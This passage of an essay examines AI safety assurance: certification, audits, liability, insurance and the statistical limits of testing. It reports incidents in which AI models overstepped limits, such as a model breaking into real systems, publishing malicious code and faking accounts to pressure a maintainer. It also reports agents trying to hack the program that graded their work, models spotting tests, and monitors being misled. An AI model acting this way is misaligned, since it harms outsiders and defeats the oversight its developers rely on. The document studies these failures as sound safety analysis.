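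If more than two-thirds of the agents were safe, customers would pay over $80,000 and the safe suppliers could survive. But each supplier would still be tempted to spend less on safety, because the price depends on how safe the average agent is, not on how safe that supplier's agent is.

A trusted certificate can solve this problem. If a certifier reliably identifies safe agents and charges $5,000 per certificate, customers will pay up to $100,000 for a certified agent, and its supplier can make $15,000.

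A lax certifier can bring the problem back. If it also passes one in five unsafe agents, a certified agent is worth $90,000 on average and the safe supplier makes at most $5,000 on each sale. If it passes half of them, the value falls to $80,000 and the safe supplier loses $5,000 on each sale. But the certifier earns another $5,000 whenever it passes an unsafe agent, so it profits from being lax until customers notice.

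In a 2011 study of privacy seals on websites, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The checks were weak, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

Changing who pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute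 less. AI safety is harder to remeasure than smoke from a chimney, so the same reform might work less well for AI auditors.

### What business customers ask for

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that large customers are starting to ask AI suppliers how they handle security. Armilla AI, which sells insurance for AI products, advertises to suppliers that have "a deal waiting on proof of AI coverage". Armilla has an interest in saying that customers demand such proof, and neither source measures how many do.

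When customers do ask, good evidence can speed up sales. Suppose each customer takes six weeks to review a supplier's agent, but only two if the agent has a certificate the customer trusts. Each sale then closes four weeks sooner, and the supplier can use the same certificate for every customer. The first few sales might still be delayed while the supplier earns the certificate.

A certificate may not cover the product a customer is buying. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit examined. An agent that passed when it could only answer questions might be much riskier once it can issue refunds.

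There is little evidence that safety affects market share. The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that companies adopt agents mainly for productivity and seldom to reduce risk. Anthropic presents itself as safety-focused and has done well with businesses. Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. But Menlo attributed much of this growth to Claude's strength at programming, so the figures don't show that customers were paying for safety.

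Customers notice the inconvenience of safeguards more easily than the harm they prevent, as Anthropic found when businesses complained about Fable 5.

### How liability makes harm a cost

Courts can give a company a reason to prevent harm that its customers don't notice. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $3 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. If the developer never has to compensate victims, the safeguard only costs it money. If it always has to compensate them in full, the safeguard saves it an average of $2 million a year after its cost. If victims win only 40% of the time, the safeguard reduces expected compensation by $2 million a year, which is less than it costs, so a developer interested only in profit would do without it.

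How often victims win depends partly on what they have to prove. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Records of thorough testing can help the company defend itself, but they can also reveal that it knew about a danger and released the product anyway. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product harmed them.

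A company may have to pay for the mistakes of an AI system that another company built. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline might try to recover such a sum from its software supplier, but software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability.

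The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives people a more direct claim against developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries and damage to personal property, but not a business's purely financial losses, which are a more likely result of a faulty AI agent doing office work. Under any of these rules, claimants can't recover more than the company is able to pay.

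### Why many insurers are excluding AI

Liability insurance replaces the small chance of a huge bill with a regular premium. If an insurer charged less for safer products, a developer would benefit from better safety every year, even if it never had an accident. Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

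Many insurers are excluding AI instead. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because nothing in them ruled it out, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

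| Form | What it removes from cover when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms and would probably adopt them soon. An exclusion of this kind applies equally to thoroughly tested products and carelessly made ones, so it gives developers no incentive to invest in assurance.

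The wording may also lead to disputes. CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Suppose a chatbot drafts the assembly instructions for a ladder, an employee edits them, and a customer falls. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's draft, and the manufacturer could blame the employee's changes.

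Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Lyons notes that they have few past AI losses to base prices on, and that one AI fault can cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $100 million in one year out of a hundred.

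Insurers' usual ways of judging computer risks may not help much with AI. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. She also argues that many companies have lost cover for AI without knowing it. Her new company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if insurers believe they lack that evidence.

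Some insurers are moving toward excluding AI, but Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that explicitly covers it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a split market with no clear standard.

The gap can affect companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses this loss to explore which kind of policy would pay. General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so it would not normally pay a company for its own lost data. A cyber policy might, if it covers mistakes by the company's own tools and not only attacks by outsiders.

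### Policies written for AI

Some companies now insure AI risks that others exclude. Armilla AI launched a policy specifically for AI liability in April 2025. It covers customers' financial losses from a model's invented facts, inaccuracies or declining performance. Lloyd's lists the company on its *Armilla AI* page as a coverholder, which means it can issue policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market.

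In January 2026, Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million per company for all claims in a policy period combined. That may be ample for a small supplier, but if one fault harmed 10,000 customers, the policy would pay them at most $2,500 each on average.

AIUC links insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1, launched in 2025. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. A supplier chooses which agent to certify and picks an auditor, who examines its documents and procedures. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Audits are annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

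ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to obtain insurance for such agents through AIUC-1 certification. Its customers have deployed more than three million of them for work such as sales and customer support. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attempts to make the system fail. Certification helped ElevenLabs obtain cover that many insurers refuse to offer, although the company had evidently sold its agents widely without insurance.

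AIUC-1 has some of the weaknesses of the lax certifier in the earlier example. The supplier chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when customers paid credit rating agencies for ratings that turned out to be inflated. In some areas, such as safety and effects on society, a supplier may be able to meet a requirement with documents alone.

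AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. ElevenLabs says the certification allowed "leading insurers" to insure it, and AIUC would not bear any part of a loss that those insurers pay.

Zeltser cites no evidence that certified agents cause fewer incidents, and AIUC-1 is so new that there has been little time to collect any. Researchers would need to compare certified and uncertified agents doing similar work. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the UK government reports that organizations with the controls required by its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organizations may be more likely to adopt these controls, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. An insurer could still use such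 a certificate to set prices, since it only needs to know which customers are less likely to claim.

### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks:

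1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

On December 3, the White House announced deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for an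 auditor to finish.

A company can therefore meet the first deadline before it has settled the standards that its auditor will check. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and was the first auditor AIUC accredited, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business. But her criticism is consistent with what happened in Gujarat, where auditors became more truthful once plants no longer chose and paid them.

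None of the accord's four commitments makes a release depend on the auditor's conclusions. The accord also has auditors report to the company's board. If the reports stay there, customers and insurers will be no better able to tell which developer is safer.

### European duties and British plans

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying many of these requirements took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidance before the requirements applied.

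The UK is trying to improve the assessors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls for a group of professional bodies and other organizations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need. According to techUK, a trade association, the roadmap describes the quality of existing AI assurance services as unclear. Buyers may therefore face the lemons problem twice, because they can't easily judge the AI product or the company that assessed it. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on the code and the skills list is under way.

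| Where | Commitment or duty | Legally binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Six developers hire external auditors | No | December 31, 2026 |
| US | The same six set minimum standards for internal controls | No | January 31, 2027 |
| EU | Developers and users meet requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| EU | They meet requirements for high-risk AI built into other regulated products | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
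| UK | Assessors follow a professional code of ethics | No | In preparation |

The EU requirements for stand-alone systems were originally due in August 2026 but were postponed by 16 months. A supplier that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than the law required, while a competitor that waited could use its money elsewhere. For most of these systems, the developer will assess its own compliance, so the law will create less work for independent assessors than it might appear to.

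### How many assessors there are

BCS, the British computing institute that chairs the UK group, cites a government estimate that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. The government thinks this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. The government's direct support is much smaller, with £11 million going to a new fund for research into assurance methods, according to ISMS.online.

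The UK government's 2024 market study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, including 84 specialists. Not all of them are accredited assessors, which are firms that a recognized body has judged competent to issue a certificate. The main accredited certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI rather than how a particular agent behaves. The US accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for that standard only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own approval in May 2025.

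No single register covers every scheme, because national bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC accredits its own auditors. Adding up the separate lists would overstate the number of auditors. BSI, for example, would count four times, because it audits for AIUC-1 and is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, Dutch and British bodies.

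## What AI tests cannot yet establish

More assessors would help customers only if the assessors had a reliable way to judge a general-purpose AI model. The engineers who checked dividers, flight software and storage services could define correct behavior in writing. Their designs stayed the same until somebody changed them, and they could test them under conditions close to real use. Developers of chatbots and AI agents are much less able to define correct behavior, rely on a design staying the same, or test under realistic conditions.

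### Writing down what the model must do

The specification for a circuit that divides one positive whole number by another fits on one line. If the circuit divides *a* by *b* and returns a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, then

a = q × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than b

For 17 divided by 5, a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2 meet the rule, but a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7 don't, because 7 is larger than 5. Each division has only one right answer, and a computer can recognize it.

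Nobody knows how to turn "This assistant never deceives" into a rule that a computer can check. Deceiving people means, roughly, trying to make them believe something you think is false, so a checker would have to determine what the assistant believes, what it is trying to achieve and what the listener will conclude. A checker that only looked for false sentences would flag an assistant that unknowingly repeats a textbook's mistake or writes lines for a villain in a play. It would also miss deception that uses true sentences. For example, an agent that skips the tests it expects to fail can truthfully report that every test it ran passed.

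Galois' *Formal methods + AI* describes the same difficulty in image recognition, where nobody can say which patterns of pixel values show a stop sign and which show a tree. Developers tend to use machine learning for the tasks where they can't write the rule themselves.

Uncertainty about what a model believes has already complicated a safety investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It said the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, since their written reasoning repeatedly described them that way. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation after concluding that the reasoning was biased toward whatever would let the models continue. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, even though they had the full transcripts and could examine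 the models' internal activity. An automatic test for deception would therefore have difficulty settling the question.

Developers can write narrower rules, such as "the chatbot must not report a refund that is missing from the shop's records". Hundreds of these may be useful, but a model could follow them all and still deceive someone in a way none of them covers.

### A design that keeps changing

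A proof about a circuit remains valid until an engineer changes the circuit. But according to Galois, training an AI model twice with the same process usually produces two different models, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

A test result for one input may not hold for a similar one. If a program computes y = 2x, you can use its results for 2 and 2.1 to estimate its results for inputs in between. You often can't do this with neural networks, the type of program behind today's chatbots. Galois gives the example of an image classifier that labels a dog as an ostrich after someone adds noise too faint for people to see.

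Anthropic's account of how it chose the final version of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to judge a change in training. The company trained one version with some impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was no larger than those Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

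Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehavior. Anyone who tried the model could see that it had become easier to use, but the loss of alignment was too small for the tests to distinguish from chance.

### How much a clean result proves

Statistics set a limit on what testing can show even when every test passes. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

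(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures, and the tester can't determine from the tests where in that range the true number lies. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion trials without a failure. At ten cents each, these would cost $300 million, and the tester would have to repeat them for the next version of the model.

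Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft software in 1993. Showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand computers running continuously would take about 340 years to complete those hours.

The 3/n bound also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model behaves well except when its task is impossible, and then does something harmful half the time. If one use in 1,000 involves an impossible task, a billion uses will produce about 500,000 failures. A random sample of 10,000 uses would include about ten impossible tasks and about five failures, so the tester would almost certainly notice. But if every test task had a solution, the model could pass all 10,000. The 3/n bound would then give at most 300,000 failures in a billion uses,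 well below the true number.

Attackers make the sample even less representative, because they search for the inputs that cause failure and then use them again and again.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's pre-release tests had a gap of this kind. The company's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that real computers installed, then got into a security company's database.

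Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. The company found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own, and considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts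 to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulator with no internet connection to find out why it happened. They added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 notes, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

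The researchers separately asked the model about the same situation. After about four notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. An evaluation consisting of questions about right and wrong, which is among the cheapest kinds to run, would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

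AISI and Anthropic then each built simulated exercises to see how common this behavior was:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% of runs | 82% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, so the problem wasn't confined to one company.

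Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate. But AISI ran each of 100 scenarios three times. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 3%. Either figure applies only to exercises like AISI's, and only if the model would behave the same way when it wasn't being tested.

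### Models that recognize a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

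A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily act differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behavior changed.

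AISI found that Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Later Anthropic models did so far more often and misbehaved far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or just better at spotting tests.

Anthropic thinks training deserves some of the credit. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it a wider range of alignment tasks than the released model had received. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This is fairly good evidence that the training changed something, because both models started from the same half-trained version. But these scores also come from simulated scenarios, so the extra training could also have made the model more likely to notice when it is being tested.

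A test can make a model look worse than it is if the model decides that its surroundings are fake and that nothing it does there matters. In every run of Anthropic's exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model treated either the systems or the people as unreal. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still recommends taking such results seriously, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while insisting that they were simulated.

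More tests that a model recognizes as tests can't establish how it behaves when it doesn't think it's being tested. A billion clean trials of this kind would put a tight limit only on its failure rate in recognizable trials. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. If a release gate required that assessment, the developer couldn't satisfy the requirement by paying for more tests of the same kind.

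Developers can also monitor models during real use, which avoids artificial conditions. But one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the company's worst incident. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor, too, had accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated.

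### Checking the output instead of the model

People can trust a program without trusting the AI that wrote it if a proof checker has verified the program. This software takes a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely. If an AI writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again, so its mistakes waste computing time but don't reach customers. The result doesn't depend on what the AI believes or whether it recognizes a test.

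Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. In 2009, researchers proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 11 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code, plus about nine more to develop the methods and tools. AI can now do much of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

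Those problems were far smaller than an operating system. Galois' *AI + formal methods* describes work on real products, including using AI to verify existing software for private network connections. The company writes that AI makes proof "dramatically faster, cheaper" and easier for non-experts, but it sells this service and gives no prices or timings.

As proofs take less effort, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work, because a program can be proved to meet a poor specification, as in the binary search example. If a company asks an AI for a program that sorts its customers by name, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will meet the specification.

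An AI can draft the specification too, but somebody has to check that it describes what the company wants. A model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to favor specifications that are easy to satisfy. Reviewers can catch some weak specifications by writing deliberately bad programs, such as the one that returns an empty list, and checking whether the specification rejects them. They will still miss requirements nobody thought of, as happened with the 737 MAX and with some of the faults that Intel's proofs missed.

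Proof can also help contain an agent whose own behavior nobody can verify, because "This program can open connections only to the addresses on this list" is a precise statement about ordinary software. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But customers want agents that can send emails, buy things and change other people's files, and a list of permitted addresses can't block fraudulent emails while allowing helpful ones.

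### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from an AI's code to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out an approach with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

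Suppose an AI proposes how to route electricity through a grid. The world model would contain the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand. The specification might be that no line may carry more than its limit. The operators would not need to understand the AI, but the verifier would have to prove that the plan respects every limit across the whole range of demand, or that the chance of an overload is below a stated figure. If it couldn't, the operators would use a simpler plan they already knew to be safe.

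In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers that worry people are physical. A proof's guarantee is only as good as its model of the world, and he argues that the most serious threats involve systems too complicated to model accurately. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, researchers would need a reliable model of the human body and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles soon enough to help.

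Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be imperfect. It can include its own uncertainty, and engineers can make it cautious, for instance by assuming higher demand on a power grid than has ever occurred. This works best where the science is well understood and a cautious plan is still useful. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model would have to predict what people will believe and do after reading its answers. Almost no answer would pass if the model allowed for every possible reaction, but the proof wouldn't cover any reactions the model left out.

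## Why private incentives leave serious risks unaddressed

Developers can use better tests and proofs to learn how dangerous a release might be. Whether they then pay to make it safer depends partly on who would bear the losses from an accident.

### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose another week of checking would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, that week prevents $100 million of harm, twice what it costs. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the check saves it $10 million on average, so it has a financial reason to skip the check. Economists call the other nine-tenths an externality, a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision. The earlier time model also omits costs to other people, since it counts only the developer's own delays.

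The developer would need to bear at least half of the harm before the check paid for itself. Courts and insurers can raise its share, but its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $4 billion, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth $40 million to them. That is less than the check costs, so they would skip it even if the law made the company liable for all of the harm. If an accident bankrupts the company, its owners lose the same amount whether it does $5 billion of damage or $500 billion.

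The $50 million is an imperfect measure of what the delay costs society. Some of the lost sales go to rivals, whose customers still get a useful product. But people who would have benefited from the new model have to wait a week for it, and the developer's accounts don't include their loss.

A company may also skip a worthwhile check because it underestimates the danger. A comment on *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that factual disagreements matter more in practice than differing interests. If the managers in this example thought the check lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would value it at $10 million even if their company had to pay for all the harm.

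### Faults that customers punish and faults they miss

Companies lose money over faults that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to them. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI noticed it within days and withdrew the update. A visible fault can be expensive even when it does little harm. The Pentium's division fault rarely affected real work, but any owner could reproduce it by dividing the right two numbers, and Intel eventually replaced the chips.

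Companies have much less incentive to prevent rare faults. If skipping a check adds a 1% chance of disaster each year, a company that skips it still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without that disaster. It also releases products sooner than its careful rivals, and investors may conclude it is better run. Delayed harm also weakens the incentive. If an AI agent writes a security flaw into a program today and a criminal exploits it in three years, the managers who approved the agent may have left, and it may be unclear which model wrote the code.

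Some harm is spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to complain. If a product does $5 of damage to each of 100 million people, the total is $500 million, but few of them would sue. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of Meta, which they say knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content on Facebook, in order to protect its market share. Any resulting political division would have harmed people who never used the site.

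A near miss may cost an AI company almost nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His company competes with OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

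### When safer technology leads to bolder use

People may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which researchers call risk compensation. Making safety cheaper may therefore fail to reduce total harm, even if companies do more checking when each check costs less. If a safeguard cuts the harm from each use by 90% and the developer then allows 20 times as much use, total harm doubles.

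Evidence from road safety is mixed on whether safety measures lead drivers to take more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced deaths, because drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. A study of a Munich taxi company found that cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them. Observers posing as passengers noticed that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply. Accidents fell across the fleet after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs. But a 2003 study of American seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more reckless driving.

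AI developers use safeguards to justify bolder releases, as Anthropic did when it offered Fable 5 to the public after restricting Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that total harm rose, and the wider release also brought more benefits.

Stafford and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when risk compensation would outweigh a safety improvement. Two rival states race to be the first to use a powerful technology, and a disaster would harm both. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster. States learn over time, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risking a disaster. Each state loses 1 point if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner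 loses nothing and the other state loses between 0 and 1 point, depending on how hostile the rivals are.

In the charts that illustrate the model, an attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster and a 45% chance of winning, and otherwise achieves nothing. An attempt with the powerful version achieves nothing only 5% of the time. In each period, a state has a 25% chance of reaching the next level of knowledge. Applying these rules to two states tied at the middle level gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster:

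| Risk per attempt with the powerful version | Total risk if losing costs 0.3 | Total risk if losing costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% |

When the penalty for losing is 0.3 and the powerful version has a 22% risk, both states can settle on the weaker version. If researchers cut the risk to 18%, each state would gain by switching to the powerful version. Both switch, and the total risk more than doubles. Further improvements lower the total because neither state has a more powerful version to switch to, but the risk per attempt has to fall to about 8% before the total returns to its original level.

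When the penalty for losing is 0.6, the states fear losing so much that they use the powerful version even at 22%. Safety research can't make them any bolder, so each improvement in the table reduces the total risk.

The calculation assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome in which neither would gain by changing only its own choice. If they trusted each other less, they might use the powerful version even in the first case, and then the improvement to 18% would help there too. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making the weaker version safer, or by waiting to share a partial improvement until it is large enough to reduce the total risk, but they don't argue against safety research in general.

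Unlike the states in this model, companies may bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. To such a company, losing the race looks worse relative to a disaster, which puts it closer to the right-hand column. The argument that safety work backfires may therefore be weakest for companies that ignore most of the harm, since they would release their most powerful models anyway.

A company's position in the race may also affect how much risk it takes. In the model, a state that badly wants to win and still has a reasonable chance is more reckless when it has fallen behind than when it is level with its rival. Similarly, in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified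 game, so it can't show how the head of an AI company would act with billions of dollars at stake.

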